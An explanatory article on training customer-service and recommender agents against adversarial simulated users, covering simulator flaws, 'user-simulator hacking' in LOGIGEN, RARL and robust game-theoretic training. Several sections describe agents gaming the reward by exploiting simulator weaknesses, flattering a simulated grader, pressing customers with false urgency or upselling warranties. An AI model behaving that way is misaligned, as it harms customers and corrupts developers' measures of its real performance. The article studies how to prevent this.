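# Training conversational and recommender agents against adversarial simulated users

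## Simulated users and the flaws that policies exploit in them

Training against adversarial simulated users is a machine learning technique that aims to make chatbots, tool-using assistants and recommender systems reliable with real people. Developers often train such systems by trial and error. Because trials with real customers are too slow and expensive, a program plays the customer instead. This simulated user never copies people perfectly, and a system that practises on it long enough can learn habits that work only on the program. The technique trains the simulated user too, so that it becomes as hard to serve as a person plausibly could be, in the hope that such habits stop working.

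*A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) dates the first treatment of dialogue as a reinforcement-learning problem to 1997, and lists a user simulator from the same year that was learned from recorded conversations. More recently, large language models (LLMs) have come to play both the assistant and the customer.

### A conversation as a reinforcement-learning problem

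In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. Researchers usually model this process as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

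When a customer wants to move a flight, the state is everything said so far, together with the results of any database look-ups, and the action is the agent's next message or its next call to the booking software. The software determines the response to a call and the customer determines the response to a message, so the customer is part of the agent's environment, just as the database is. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by defining a "text world model" as a function from a state and an action to a textual description of the next state. A user's reply counts as such a description, as does a webpage or a terminal output.

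The developer has to turn a conversation's success or failure into a numerical reward. In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) used a simple scheme for a restaurant-booking agent. The agent receives +1 if the task succeeds, −1 if it fails, and −0.1 for each additional turn, up to a limit of ten turns. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Ignoring the discount, a booking that takes five additional turns earns 0.5. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate scheme in *LOGIGEN*, a system from Baidu and Tsinghua University that generates practice tasks for customer-service agents. LOGIGEN counts the differences between the current database and the one a correct solution would produce. If there are four differences at the start, a tool call that removes one earns 0.25. A call that breaks a business rule incurs a fixed penalty.

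Write V(π, u) for the value of policy π with user u, meaning the average total reward over many conversations:

V(π, u) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The second argument is easy to forget because most reinforcement learning problems have only one environment, which usually goes unnamed. Here there are at least two, the simulated user and the people who will eventually use the product, and the rest of the discussion depends on the difference between them.

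Training raises V by comparing attempts at the same task. In LOGIGEN, the agent attempts each task eight times, the program scores each attempt against the average of the eight, and an update to the policy makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. The update doesn't take into account why an attempt did well, so it treats skilful handling of a confused customer the same as a lucky phrase that made the simulator reveal the answer, if both score the same.

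### Why a program plays the customer

LOGIGEN's training run had 1,000 steps, with a batch of 64 and eight attempts per task. That makes between 64,000 and 512,000 conversations, depending on whether the batch counts conversations or tasks. By comparison, a study that had real people go through all 165 tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test with airline and retail scenarios, needed 451 participants to collect 495 conversations, three per task. Besides the cost, training with real users is difficult because, as Kwan and colleagues note, an untrained agent's early failures discourage people from talking to it when it most needs practice.

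The oldest common kind of simulated user follows hand-written rules. An agenda-based simulator draws a random goal (an Italian restaurant, moderate price, a table for five on Monday) and keeps the steps toward it on a stack. It says something to advance the top step, and removes that step once the agent has dealt with it. The simulator stays on task, but someone has to write the rules, and Shi and colleagues found many corner cases even in restaurant search.

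A simulator can also be a neural network trained on recorded conversations to predict what the user says next from the dialogue so far and the user's goal. This avoids writing rules by hand, but the simulator tends to lose track of the user's goal. When Shi and colleagues built six simulators for the same restaurant task and asked people to rate them, the one trained end to end scored 3.18 for sticking to its goal and 2.64 overall. A hybrid that learned what to do next but used fixed sentence templates scored 4.98 for sticking to its goal and 4.74 overall.

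Most current work prompts a general-purpose LLM with a persona, a goal and rules such as not revealing its order number until asked. This takes minutes to set up and produces a simulated user that is fluent in any domain. Newer systems combine the approaches. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains an LLM on human conversations and then on a set of 13 realistic behaviour patterns, while *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) brings back the agenda stack and lets an LLM operate it.

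### What prompted simulators get wrong

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study with 451 participants, provides the best measurement of how much simulated users differ from people. It kept the agent fixed (GPT-5.2) and varied only the customer, who was either a real participant or one of 31 LLM simulators. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching a high of 77.8%. Differences in the transcripts may explain the gap. People wrote short turns 29% of the time and polite ones 15.3% of the time, compared with 1% and 49% for the simulator built on GPT-4o. Simulators also packed names, emails and order numbers into their messages, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to politely try another approach where a person would have complained. In a small trial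 on 50 tasks, a persona prompt based on these findings moved some features toward human levels but made the overall match worse.

Zheng and colleagues counted conversations in which the agent succeeded although the simulated user had broken its own instructions. These made up 48.1% to 60.6% of all successes with the baseline simulators, and still 33.6% with ARGUS. Most often, the simulated user broke a constraint, such as by revealing something it was supposed to hold back or by accepting an offer at $110 on a strict budget of $100. In a related fault, labeled the "Yes-Man" in their grading rubric, the simulated user confirms a detail that the agent has made up. A conversation counted as flawed if it failed any one of twelve checks, including some for formatting or repetition, which don't help the agent. The percentages are therefore an upper bound on the share of successes caused by the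 simulator's mistakes.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real users in four countries on τ-bench's retail tasks and found that simulators overestimate the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimate it on hard ones. Changing the LLM that simulated the user shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

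### The simulator loophole

An easy simulator overstates how good an agent is, but easiness alone does not harm training. If a simulator added exactly 14 points to the success rate of every possible policy, the best policy with the simulator would also be the best with people, and training would find it. Problems arise when the simulator adds more points for some policies than for others.

Define the excess of a policy as

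excess(π) = V(π, simulator) − V(π, real users)

A simulator loophole is agent behaviour for which this quantity is positive: it earns more from the simulated user than it would from people. Rearranged, the definition also shows what training does with it:

V(π, simulator) = V(π, real users) + excess(π)

Training on the simulator climbs the left-hand side. It is therefore climbing a sum, and a gain in either term counts the same.

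Suppose a customer service agent could learn either of two policies. The first asks the customer specific questions as they come up. The second opens every conversation by asking for everything at once, including what the customer would settle for if the original request fails. Real people answer that question badly because they have not worked out their fallback yet, but a prompted LLM has its whole scenario in front of it and may recite it. To use invented numbers, say the first policy succeeds 64% of the time with people and 70% with the simulator, while the second succeeds 50% of the time with people and 90% with the simulator. Training against the simulator will favor the second policy, raising the measured success rate by 20 points while the success rate with real customers falls by 14.

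The damage probably comes late in training. At first, an agent can learn many things that help with any user, such as how to look up an order or when a refund is allowed. Once it has learned these, further gains in reward would come mostly from exploiting the simulated user's flaws.

The definition doesn't specify who the "real users" are. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well, so the same policy can have a small excess for one population and a large one for another. Any claim that an agent is free of loopholes should therefore specify the population it covers.

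### Two neighbours of the loophole

Some tricks that agents learn from simulated users also work on people. If an agent learns to press customers with false urgency, and real customers give in at the same rate as simulated ones, the tactic has no excess success in simulation. The simulator has accurately reproduced a human susceptibility, and making it more realistic would not remove the problem, because the fault lies in what the developer chose to reward.

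A loophole is harder to delimit when real people share the simulator's weakness to a lesser degree. Suppose an agent is rewarded for selling an extended warranty and learns to ask, "Most customers add the warranty, shall I put it on?" A Yes-Man simulator agrees 95% of the time, while real customers agree 40% of the time. By the definition, the 55-point difference is a loophole. The remaining 40 points are sales to real people, some of whom did not want the warranty. If a developer repairs the simulator so that it agrees 40% of the time, the loophole is completely closed, but the agent may keep asking the question.

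The other similar fault is an error in the reward judge, the program or model that scores a finished conversation. A judge can misgrade a conversation even when the user is a real person. Zhou and colleagues found evidence of this in conversations between agents and people, with no simulator involved. Of the conversations that received full marks from τ-bench's automatic check, participants rated 33% as failed or only partly successful. Of those that failed the check, participants rated 70.6% as successful. (Some participants may have believed an agent that wrongly claimed to have finished.) In principle, two tests can distinguish a grading error from a loophole in the simulated user. A loophole stops earning reward when people replace the simulated user and the judge stays the same, while a grading error disappears when a different judge scores the same transcripts.

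The swaps are hard to carry out when one model both simulates the user and grades the agent. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes simulators that agree with the agent's mistakes, so that agents learn to seek the simulator's approval instead of task success. Suppose the reward is a satisfaction score that the simulated user gives at the end, and the agent learns that flattery raises it. Whether the flattery worked on the customer or on the grader depends on what the score is for. If the developer wants satisfied customers, the score is part of the user's behaviour, and the agent has found a simulator loophole because real customers would have given a lower score. If the developer wants correct bookings and uses satisfaction as a stand-in, the same flattery exploits a bad judge, and a more humanlike simulator may not help much.

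### LOGIGEN's experiment on simulator hacking

Zeng and colleagues tested whether agents exploit a simulator's flaws in practice, which they call "user-simulator hacking". They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a subset of the LOGIGEN tasks, without the usual initial training on worked examples, and used DeepSeek-V3.2 to simulate the customer. They ran the training twice, with the simulator at a different temperature each time.

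Temperature controls how random an LLM's choice of words is. At 1.0, the model picks each continuation with the probability it assigns to it. At 0.1, the odds between any two continuations are raised to the tenth power, so a 60-to-40 choice becomes about 98 to 2. The low-temperature customer therefore reacts in nearly the same way each time the same situation occurs, and an agent can learn exactly which words trigger which reaction.

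The agent trained with the predictable customer learned faster and reached higher reward. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents at successive points in training, with a different model, GPT-4.1, as the customer. The score of the agent from the low-temperature run rose, peaked at around step 600 to 700 in the retail tasks, and then fell sharply, while its training reward stayed high. Its score did not decline when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the test customer. The agent from the high-temperature run received less reward during training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's.

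We would expect this late damage from the definition. The result is more telling because LOGIGEN bases its reward on the state of a database, which the agent can't change through charm alone. Whatever the agent was exploiting had to come through what the simulated customer said, such as extra hints about the task.

Zeng and colleagues describe the fall as a loss of true task competence, but they measure competence with a second simulated user, so the result shows specialisation to DeepSeek-V3.2 and the effect on people has to be inferred. Testing that effect requires a trial with human participants, such as the one that *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) ran on assistants trained with different simulators. The higher training reward at low temperature could also arise without exploitation, because a simulated customer that speaks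 more randomly makes more mistakes, which makes some tasks harder to finish. This would explain the gap between the training curves, but not why one agent got worse with GPT-4.1 after step 700.

Specialisation does not always grow with training, either. In an exploratory experiment, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with two OpenAI models of different sizes as the simulated user. After four epochs (passes through the training tasks), each agent did better with the simulator it had trained on, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight epochs, the order had reversed. An agent's advantage with its own simulator therefore appears less stable than LOGIGEN's retail curve alone would suggest.

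Zeng and colleagues respond to their result by recommending more variety. They regard a higher temperature as only a first step and also suggest using different LLMs as the customer, a range of personas, users who behave imperfectly and interrupt at random, and harder tasks. Variety helps because a phrase that works on one customer in ten is worth a tenth as much to the policy as a phrase that works on all of them. But whether random variation produces customers who resist a given exploit is a matter of luck. If nine in ten share the weakness, the exploit keeps nine tenths of its value, and the procedure doesn't include a search for behavior that defeats it, which an adversarial user would provide.

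### Three uses of the word "adversarial"

The literature on simulated users applies "adversarial" to three quite different things, sometimes in neighbouring paragraphs.

In the first, the adversary is a discriminator, a second model that tries to tell simulated users from real ones, and the simulator earns reward by fooling it. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains simulators this way and keeps retraining the discriminator so that the simulator cannot settle on tricks for fooling it. The simulator is trained to resemble people, and the agent's reward is not used.

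Security researchers use "adversarial user" to mean an attacker, someone who wants the agent to leak another customer's data, ignore its operator's rules or produce something dangerous. An attacker doesn't need help with a real task, such as changing a flight, so the right response is usually to refuse.

An adversarial user here plays a customer with an ordinary request, but is trained, or selected by a search procedure, to make the agent's reward low. Its difficulty adapts to the agent's weaknesses, unlike that of a fixed set of difficult characters written in advance. LOGIGEN has 2,384 tasks tagged "adversarial", with customers who are stubborn or hold false beliefs, but these customers do not change during training. An opponent that learns can drop one form of resistance once the agent has mastered it and try another. Without constraints, it can also learn to stop making sense, since that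 is the surest way to make an agent fail.

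## The game between the agent and the adversarial user

Training against a learned opponent comes from robotics, where the flawed simulator is a physics engine. A robot trained to walk on simulated carpet may fall on ice. In 2005 Morimoto and Doya, drawing on control theory, proposed treating such mismatches as if an opponent had caused them. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a training procedure for neural networks.

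Pinto and colleagues started from the idea that an error in the simulator acts like an extra force on the robot. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the robot meets extra drag at its feet. They considered it infeasible to list everything that might differ, such as friction and mass, and vary each item during training. Instead, they trained a second neural network to push the robot wherever a push did the most harm. A robot that learns to stay upright against these pushes should also cope with simulator errors that resemble them.

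### A zero-sum Markov game

A Markov game is a Markov decision process with more than one player, here the agent and the adversary. At each step both players observe the same state, each picks an action, and the next state depends on both actions. The agent receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, so the adversary gains what the agent loses.

In V(π, u), let u now stand for the adversary's policy and U for the set of policies open to it. The agent's objective is

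max_π min_{u ∈ U} V(π, u)

The inner minimum is the lowest reward a policy π receives against any adversary, which is the policy's worst-case value. The outer maximum selects the policy with the highest worst-case value.

The choice of U matters a lot. Pinto and colleagues chose the points on the agent's body where the adversary could push and capped the size of the push. With a cap of zero, the game is ordinary reinforcement learning. As the cap rises, the agent prepares for rarer and worse conditions. They compare this to maximising the "conditional value at risk", which is the average reward over the worst few percent of cases. The percentage, like the cap, sets how extreme the conditions are.

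Solving such a game exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of possible actions. RARL approximates a solution by turns:

1. Give both policies random starting weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run the agent against it, collect the results and improve the agent's policy, for a set number of updates.
3. Freeze the agent. Collect new results and improve the adversary's policy with the sign of the reward reversed, again for a set number of updates.
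4. Return to step 2 and repeat until the policies settle.

A frozen player is just part of the environment, so each phase is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and any standard algorithm will do.

### Experiments with simulated robots

Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated bodies: a pendulum balanced on a cart, a two-legged "half-cheetah", a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a walker. The adversary could, for example, push the hopper's foot, or the cheetah's torso and both feet. For each task, they trained 50 policies from different random starts and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary.

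When nothing disturbed the robots at test time, the policies trained adversarially with RARL still had a higher average reward on the four harder tasks than those trained without an adversary. The gap between the best single policies was smaller. RARL's best policy scored higher on the half-cheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and the walker (5,854 against 5,418), the same on the pendulum, and slightly lower on the swimmer and the hopper. On the hopper, at least, the higher average seems to have come from fewer bad training runs, since RARL's best run was no better than the best run without an adversary.

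The tests closer to the method's purpose changed the torso's mass or the floor's friction after training. RARL's policies kept more of their reward over most of the range. They were also more robust to a new adversary trained against the finished policy. All these tests used the same physics engine with different settings, so they are evidence about transfer between simulators, much like LOGIGEN's switch from DeepSeek-V3.2 to GPT-4.1 as the test customer.

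The adversaries learned some fairly subtle attacks. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so that the pole would fall unless the cart sped up further, perhaps running off the end of its track. A push the other way would have been easier to handle, because the cart could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues warned that the agent can overfit to an adversary that never changes, so both players have to keep learning. They also warned that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from completing the task.

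In dialogue, the second failure would come from an overly obstructive customer. LOGIGEN's training compares eight attempts at the same task. If the customer makes all eight fail equally, the update is zero, and the agent learns nothing from that customer, however long training lasts.

### Robust Markov decision processes

RARL has an older relative with firmer guarantees. In 2005 Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published work on robust Markov decision processes, in which the designer doesn't know the transition rule exactly but can name a set that contains it. For every state s and action a there is a set P(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state, and "nature" picks the worst one. The value of a state then satisfies

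V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ · min_{p ∈ P(s, a)} Σ_{s′} p(s′) V(s′) ]

Suppose an agent can make one of two offers and receives a reward of 1 if the customer accepts. From past data, the developer believes that between 50% and 70% of customers accept offer A, and between 55% and 60% accept offer B. A planner that uses the middle of each range chooses A (60% against 57.5%). A robust planner compares the lower ends and chooses B (55% against 50%).

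The calculation works backwards from the end of the task, one state at a time, and finds the true minimum over the set. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, note that this is tractable for small problems whose states fit in a table. Conversations have too many states for that. RARL replaces the explicit set with the actions available to an adversary, and the exact minimum with the worst outcome the adversary has learned to cause. This scales much better, but an agent may withstand a learned adversary only because that adversary is weak.

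The equation can also produce a customer unlike any real person, because nature chooses the worst reply separately at every state. Each reply may be plausible by itself, but together they can describe someone who is suspicious about the price, then careless with a card number, then suspicious again.

### From forces to messages

The parts of RARL map onto a conversation fairly directly.

| Part of the game | Simulated robot | Conversation |
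|---|---|---|
| State | Joint angles and velocities | Everything said so far and all tool results |
| Agent's action | Forces at the joints | The next message or tool call |
| Adversary's action | A push on the body | The user's next message |
| Limit on the adversary | Maximum force | Permitted departure from the nominal user's behaviour |
| Reward | Moving forward or staying upright | Completing the task |
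| Players | Two small neural networks | Two language models |

Both language models can learn by policy gradient, the family of methods that makes an output more or less probable according to how the episode turned out. Let G be the total reward of a conversation and b the average over comparable conversations. Write h_t for the conversation up to turn t, m_t for the agent's message, x_t for the user's message and g for the user's private goal. With agent weights θ and user weights φ, one conversation contributes

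agent: Δθ ∝ (G − b) · Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(m_t | h_t)

user: Δφ ∝ −(G − b) · Σ_t ∇_φ log u_φ(x_t | h_t, g)

After a conversation that went worse than average for the agent, G − b is negative, so the first update makes the agent's messages less likely and the second makes the user's messages more likely. The second update does this for every message the user wrote, including those that had nothing to do with the failure. Only averaging over many conversations separates these from the messages that contributed to it. RARL alternates between the two updates, freezing one model while it trains the other, and the frozen model only generates text.

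The analogy between physical forces and adversarial users is weakest in how the adversary is limited. A capped push is added to the simulator's physics, so gravity and contact with the floor still largely determine the motion. An adversarial user writes everything the user says, so none of the nominal user's behavior remains unless the training objective preserves it. Force also has a standard unit in which to set the cap, while the length of a message is a poor measure of its effect, since a one-word refusal can do more damage than three paragraphs of complaint. KL divergence from the nominal user is one candidate measure for limiting an adversarial user.

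Conversation also differs from RARL in what the players know and when they move. In RARL, the adversary observes exactly what the robot observes, but a user knows things the agent has to ask for, such as an order number or which substitute would be acceptable. An adversarial user can make the task impossible just by withholding them. RARL's two players act simultaneously, while a user replies after seeing the agent's message. In that respect, a conversation is closer to a robust Markov decision process, where nature chooses after the agent has acted.

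### Why alternating updates can cycle or diverge

Take an agent that can either confirm every detail before booking or book at once. The adversary can play an impatient user, who leaves when asked to confirm things, or a forgetful one, who gives a wrong date and notices only when the agent reads it back. With invented success rates:

| | Impatient user | Forgetful user |
|---|---|---|
| Agent confirms | 20% | 90% |
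| Agent books at once | 90% | 20% |

If the agent starts by confirming requests before it books, the adversary learns to be impatient, and the success rate falls to 20%. The agent then trains against this fixed user, learns to book at once, and recovers to 90%. Next, the adversary learns to be forgetful, the agent goes back to confirming, and the cycle restarts. Every agent phase ends with a 90% success rate, so training looks healthy to a developer who checks only at those points, even though the resulting policy's worst-case success rate is still 20%.

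This game has an equilibrium only if the players may randomise. In an equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone. An agent that confirms in half of its conversations succeeds 55% of the time with either user. Pinto and colleagues rely on the theoretical result that such games have an equilibrium. Vinitsky and colleagues object that most of this literature looks for one fixed policy per player, and such a solution may not exist.

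Gradient methods can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which each player controls a single number. The agent picks θ to maximise θ²ω² − θω, and the adversary picks ω to minimise it. The equilibrium is at θ = ω = 0, where the payoff is 0. But wherever θω = 0.5, both slopes are zero and the payoff is −0.25. The agent has the worst θ for that ω, so changing θ in either direction would raise the payoff, but the zero slope gives gradient training no direction to follow. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that if the players start with θω above 0.5, gradient training ends on the curve θω = 0.5. They add random noise to the updates, so that training samples from a distribution of policies and can escape such points.

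A slightly more complex game can diverge outright. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar study a system whose state is a single number x, which the agent tries to keep near zero. Each player's policy is also one number, K for the agent and L for the adversary, and at every step x is multiplied by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. The system is stable when that multiplier lies between −1 and 1. It is stable at K = −4.6 and L = 0, where the multiplier is 0.63. But if K stays fixed while the adversary improves, L rises past 2.47, the multiplier exceeds 1, and x grows without limit.

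Even with a better starting point, the method fails if each player trains for too long. With K = −6.6, the adversary's best reply is L = −2.56, and the system is still stable. But if L is then frozen while the agent trains, the agent itself destabilises the system. This happens because the scoring penalises the adversary for its effort, and a frozen adversary keeps pushing in proportion to x however large the penalty becomes. The agent can therefore improve its score by letting x grow, which is the kind of exploitation the adversary was meant to prevent.

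Zhang and colleagues fix this by training the adversary to completion after each small update to the agent. They prove that this method converges to the equilibrium if the initial policy can already withstand the worst disturbance. In dialogue, a reward between 0 and 1 can't grow without limit, but an agent can still learn to exploit a frozen user. Following the method exactly would mean training one language model to completion for each update of another, so a developer would have to make do with a few adversary updates per agent update, which may not be enough.

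### Populations of adversaries

Perhaps the simplest way to address cycling is to keep several adversaries at once. Vinitsky and colleagues explain this with a robot walking east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If a single adversary always blows from the same side, the robot can lean into the wind it expects and may topple when the wind stops. With several adversaries, another can exploit that lean by blowing from the opposite side, so the robot eventually has to walk in a way that works for either wind.

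In this method, each training episode uses one adversary drawn at random from the population. All the policies update together at the end of a round, whereas RARL alternates, freezing one policy while it trains the other. The objective doesn't reward the adversaries for differing, so their variety comes from different random starting weights and from noise in training.

Vinitsky and colleagues then tested for overfitting by training several agents in separate runs and pairing each with the adversaries from the other runs. Agents trained with one adversary scored well against their own but very badly against the others, even though all the adversaries followed the same rules. Agents trained with three adversaries coped with the unfamiliar ones. A dialogue developer could run the same test with two independently trained adversarial users, and it would probably be more informative than the final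 training reward.

They also tested the agents on robots with altered friction, using settings held back from training and tuning. The figures are average rewards over ten runs.

| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
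| Random variation of mass and friction | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

The population of adversaries clearly helps the hopper, helps the half-cheetah modestly, and makes almost no difference to the ant. On separate hopper tests used for tuning, the hopper scored slightly lower with a single adversary than with none (1,094 against 1,182). Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that Pinto and colleagues got better results with one adversary because Pinto's team chose by hand which joints it could push.

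The last row is the robotic counterpart of the varied personas that Zeng and colleagues recommend for simulated customers. Random variation gave the best result on two of the three robots. On the half-cheetah it did much worse than no variation, because the agent learned to do well at low friction at the expense of reward at other friction levels. A high average can hide this tradeoff, which with customers would mean serving some groups worse in order to serve others better.

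More adversaries aren't always better. When the total amount of practice is fixed, adding adversaries leaves less for each one, and the hopper's results peaked at about three. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theory of why populations work. They suggest that a single adversary with a built-in source of randomness might do just as well. This is easy to try with a language model, since putting a randomly drawn persona in the prompt before each conversation lets the same model play an impatient user in one and a forgetful user in the next.

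Language models also remove the source of variety in the robot experiments, where small networks could start from different random weights. Adversarial users would normally start from the same pretrained model, so they might all find the same complaint that defeats the current agent. A population of simulated users may therefore need an explicit reward for differing from one another, which Vinitsky and colleagues did not need.

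### Adversaries that start weak or hold back

Several other remedies deal with an adversary that is too strong for the agent to learn from. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a system is hard to stabilise, learning to destabilise it is easier than learning to control it. If the adversary improves faster than the agent as a result, training can leave the agent less robust than before.

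Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, change what the adversary earns. Let V*(u) be the most that any agent could get when facing u. The adversary maximises

−α · V(π, u) + (1 − α) · V*(u)

With α = 1, this is RARL. At lower values the adversary is also rewarded for leaving the task solvable, and at α = 0.5 it maximises the agent's regret, the gap between V* and what the agent gets. Nobody knows V* in advance, so a second agent has to train alongside the first to estimate it. Huang and colleagues also make the agent's update account for how the adversary will respond, which requires second derivatives. The number of entries in the matrix of second derivatives is the square of the number of weights, or about 10²¹ for a 32-billion-parameter model like the one in LOGIGEN's experiment. Approximations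 exist, but this half of the method looks impractical for language models.

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, start with a weak adversary and gradually strengthen it. The adversary picks each action with probability proportional to exp(−J/α), where J is the reward the agent can expect after that action and α is a temperature. Suppose the agent can expect a reward of 0.2 after one action and 0.9 after another. The adversary picks the first, more harmful action 52% of the time at α = 10, 73% at α = 0.7, and almost always at α = 0.1. Training lowers the temperature only as fast as it can while keeping the agent's expected reward above a set threshold.

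Experiments on 15 simulated control tasks compared this method, QARL, with RARL, other methods and a baseline agent trained without an adversary. QARL's agents scored 4.2% above the baseline when a newly trained adversary attacked the finished policy, and 48.7% above it when mass, friction and similar properties changed. RARL's agents scored 5.7% below the baseline on the first test and 10.1% above it on the second. A variant that gradually raised the cap on the adversary's force, without changing its competence, scored below the baseline on both (−14.7% and −3.3%). That is a little discouraging for dialogue, where the obvious curriculum is to gradually let the simulated user depart further from the nominal user.

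The curriculum needs one change to suit conversation. An adversary at very high temperature α acts at random. Random pushes from all sides are decent practice for a robot, but a language model acting at random produces random words. The natural fix is to multiply exp(−J/α) by the probability that the nominal user would give the same reply. The adversary then behaves like the nominal user at high temperature, and as α falls it increasingly favours the ordinary replies that most hurt the agent's performance.

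The newest of these methods, RACER, makes the adversary ease off when the agent is already close to failing. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a risk score R(s) that rises when, for example, a walking robot's torso drops below a set height. The adversary's reward becomes −(r + R(s)), so it loses reward for keeping the robot in a state from which the robot can't recover. As a result, the robot spends less of its training lying on the floor. A conversation in which the customer is about to hang up is a similar state, and an adversarial user that relented at that point would give the agent a chance to practise recovery.

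RACER's other component is a penalty for disagreement between its two critics, the networks that estimate future reward. The underlying algorithm uses the lower of their two estimates to avoid overestimating the reward. Under attack, the estimates diverge, and always using the lower one underestimates the reward. The penalty doesn't apply to training schemes like LOGIGEN's, which use a group average instead of a critic.

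The evidence for RACER is thin. Against newly trained adversaries it had the highest mean on all four tasks, but the spread over five runs per task is wide, with 300 ± 47 on the walker against 254 ± 47 for QARL, and 190 ± 191 on the hopper against 145 ± 196. A penalty weight of 0.0001 improved robustness on every task, but a weight of 0.001 made it worse on every task than using no penalty. The comparison against newly trained adversaries also weakens the case for QARL, which beat plain RARL on the half-cheetah, was level with it on the cart, and fell slightly behind on the other two tasks. Five runs on four tasks aren't enough to overturn results from ten runs on fifteen tasks, but the ranking of these methods is less settled than each new paper suggests.

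### Tests outside physical control

The experiments behind QARL and RACER all use simulated bodies, as do those of Vinitsky and colleagues, who leave real robots to future work. Huang and colleagues also included a task in which a car merges onto a highway among other vehicles. This is still motion control, but some of the uncertainty comes from other drivers.

Training against a population of opponents has its longest record outside dialogue and recommendation. AlphaStar, the program that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II, trained against a set of "exploiter" agents that were trained to find weaknesses in its strategy. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, a workshop paper on zero-sum games, starts from the finding that a highly capable player can still lose badly to an opponent trained to beat it. Earlier defences made the player robust to that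 one opponent but left it vulnerable to new ones, so the paper proposes training against a population instead.

One part of RARL, its alternating updates, has been used in dialogue, in a method called MASP. The results from games are encouraging for populations of adversarial users, but attacks are easier to keep realistic in games than in conversation. The rules of StarCraft determine which moves an opponent may make, so a real player could use any attack that an exploiter finds. An adversarial user can produce any string of words, so a developer has to decide which of them a customer might actually say.

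## Why a worst-case user closes loopholes, and when it does not

Suppose a developer has made that decision and written down a plausible set U, the collection of user behaviours that the adversary may choose from. The case for training against the worst member of U is then a short argument about minimums:

1. Real users behave like some member of U. Call it u_real.
2. The minimum over a set is never larger than the value at any one member, so min_{u ∈ U} V(π, u) ≤ V(π, u_real).
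3. An agent with a worst-case value of 0.6 therefore earns at least 0.6 with real people.

If the developer uses the worst-case value as the training score, step 2 ensures that the excess, which is the training score minus the agent's value with real people, is at most zero. The agent can't get a high score by exploiting a loophole, because a tactic that fails with real people also fails with at least one user in U, so the worst-case value is low.

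The argument gives only a lower bound on the agent's value, so an agent's worst-case value can rise from 0.3 to 0.6 while its value with real people falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

It also treats "real users" as a single member of U. That member can be a composite user who gives each possible reply as often as real users in the same position do. An agent's reward with this composite equals its average reward over the population, so if U contains the composite, the floor holds for the average. For the floor to hold for each user separately, the developer has to put all of them in U, which lowers the floor to whatever the hardest user allows.

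### A flattering agent and a helpful one

Take two agents. F flatters the customer, and H helps with the task. The invented rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| | Nominal user | Sceptical user | User who refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (flatters) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| H (helps) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |

Training with the nominal user alone selects F. If U contains both the nominal and the sceptical user, F's worst-case value is 0.3 and H's is 0.6, so adversarial training selects H.

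This happens even if the sceptical user resembles no real customer, as long as flattery fails with that user and help succeeds. Steering training away from a particular exploit therefore requires weaker assumptions than the full argument does, whereas the floor of 0.6 holds only if step 1 is true.

### Real users outside the plausible set

Step 1 fails if real customers do something that no member of U does. Suppose they leave after the third question, while H usually asks five. H's value with them might then be 0.2, even though its worst-case value over U is 0.6.

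The worst-case guarantee weakens only slightly if real users differ slightly from every member of U. If conversations with real users match those of some member of U in all but a fraction δ of cases, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's value with real users is at least its worst-case value minus δ. But small differences add up over a conversation. If 5% of replies differ at each of ten turns, up to 40% of conversations can be affected, so a worst-case value of 0.6 guarantees a value of only 0.2 with real users.

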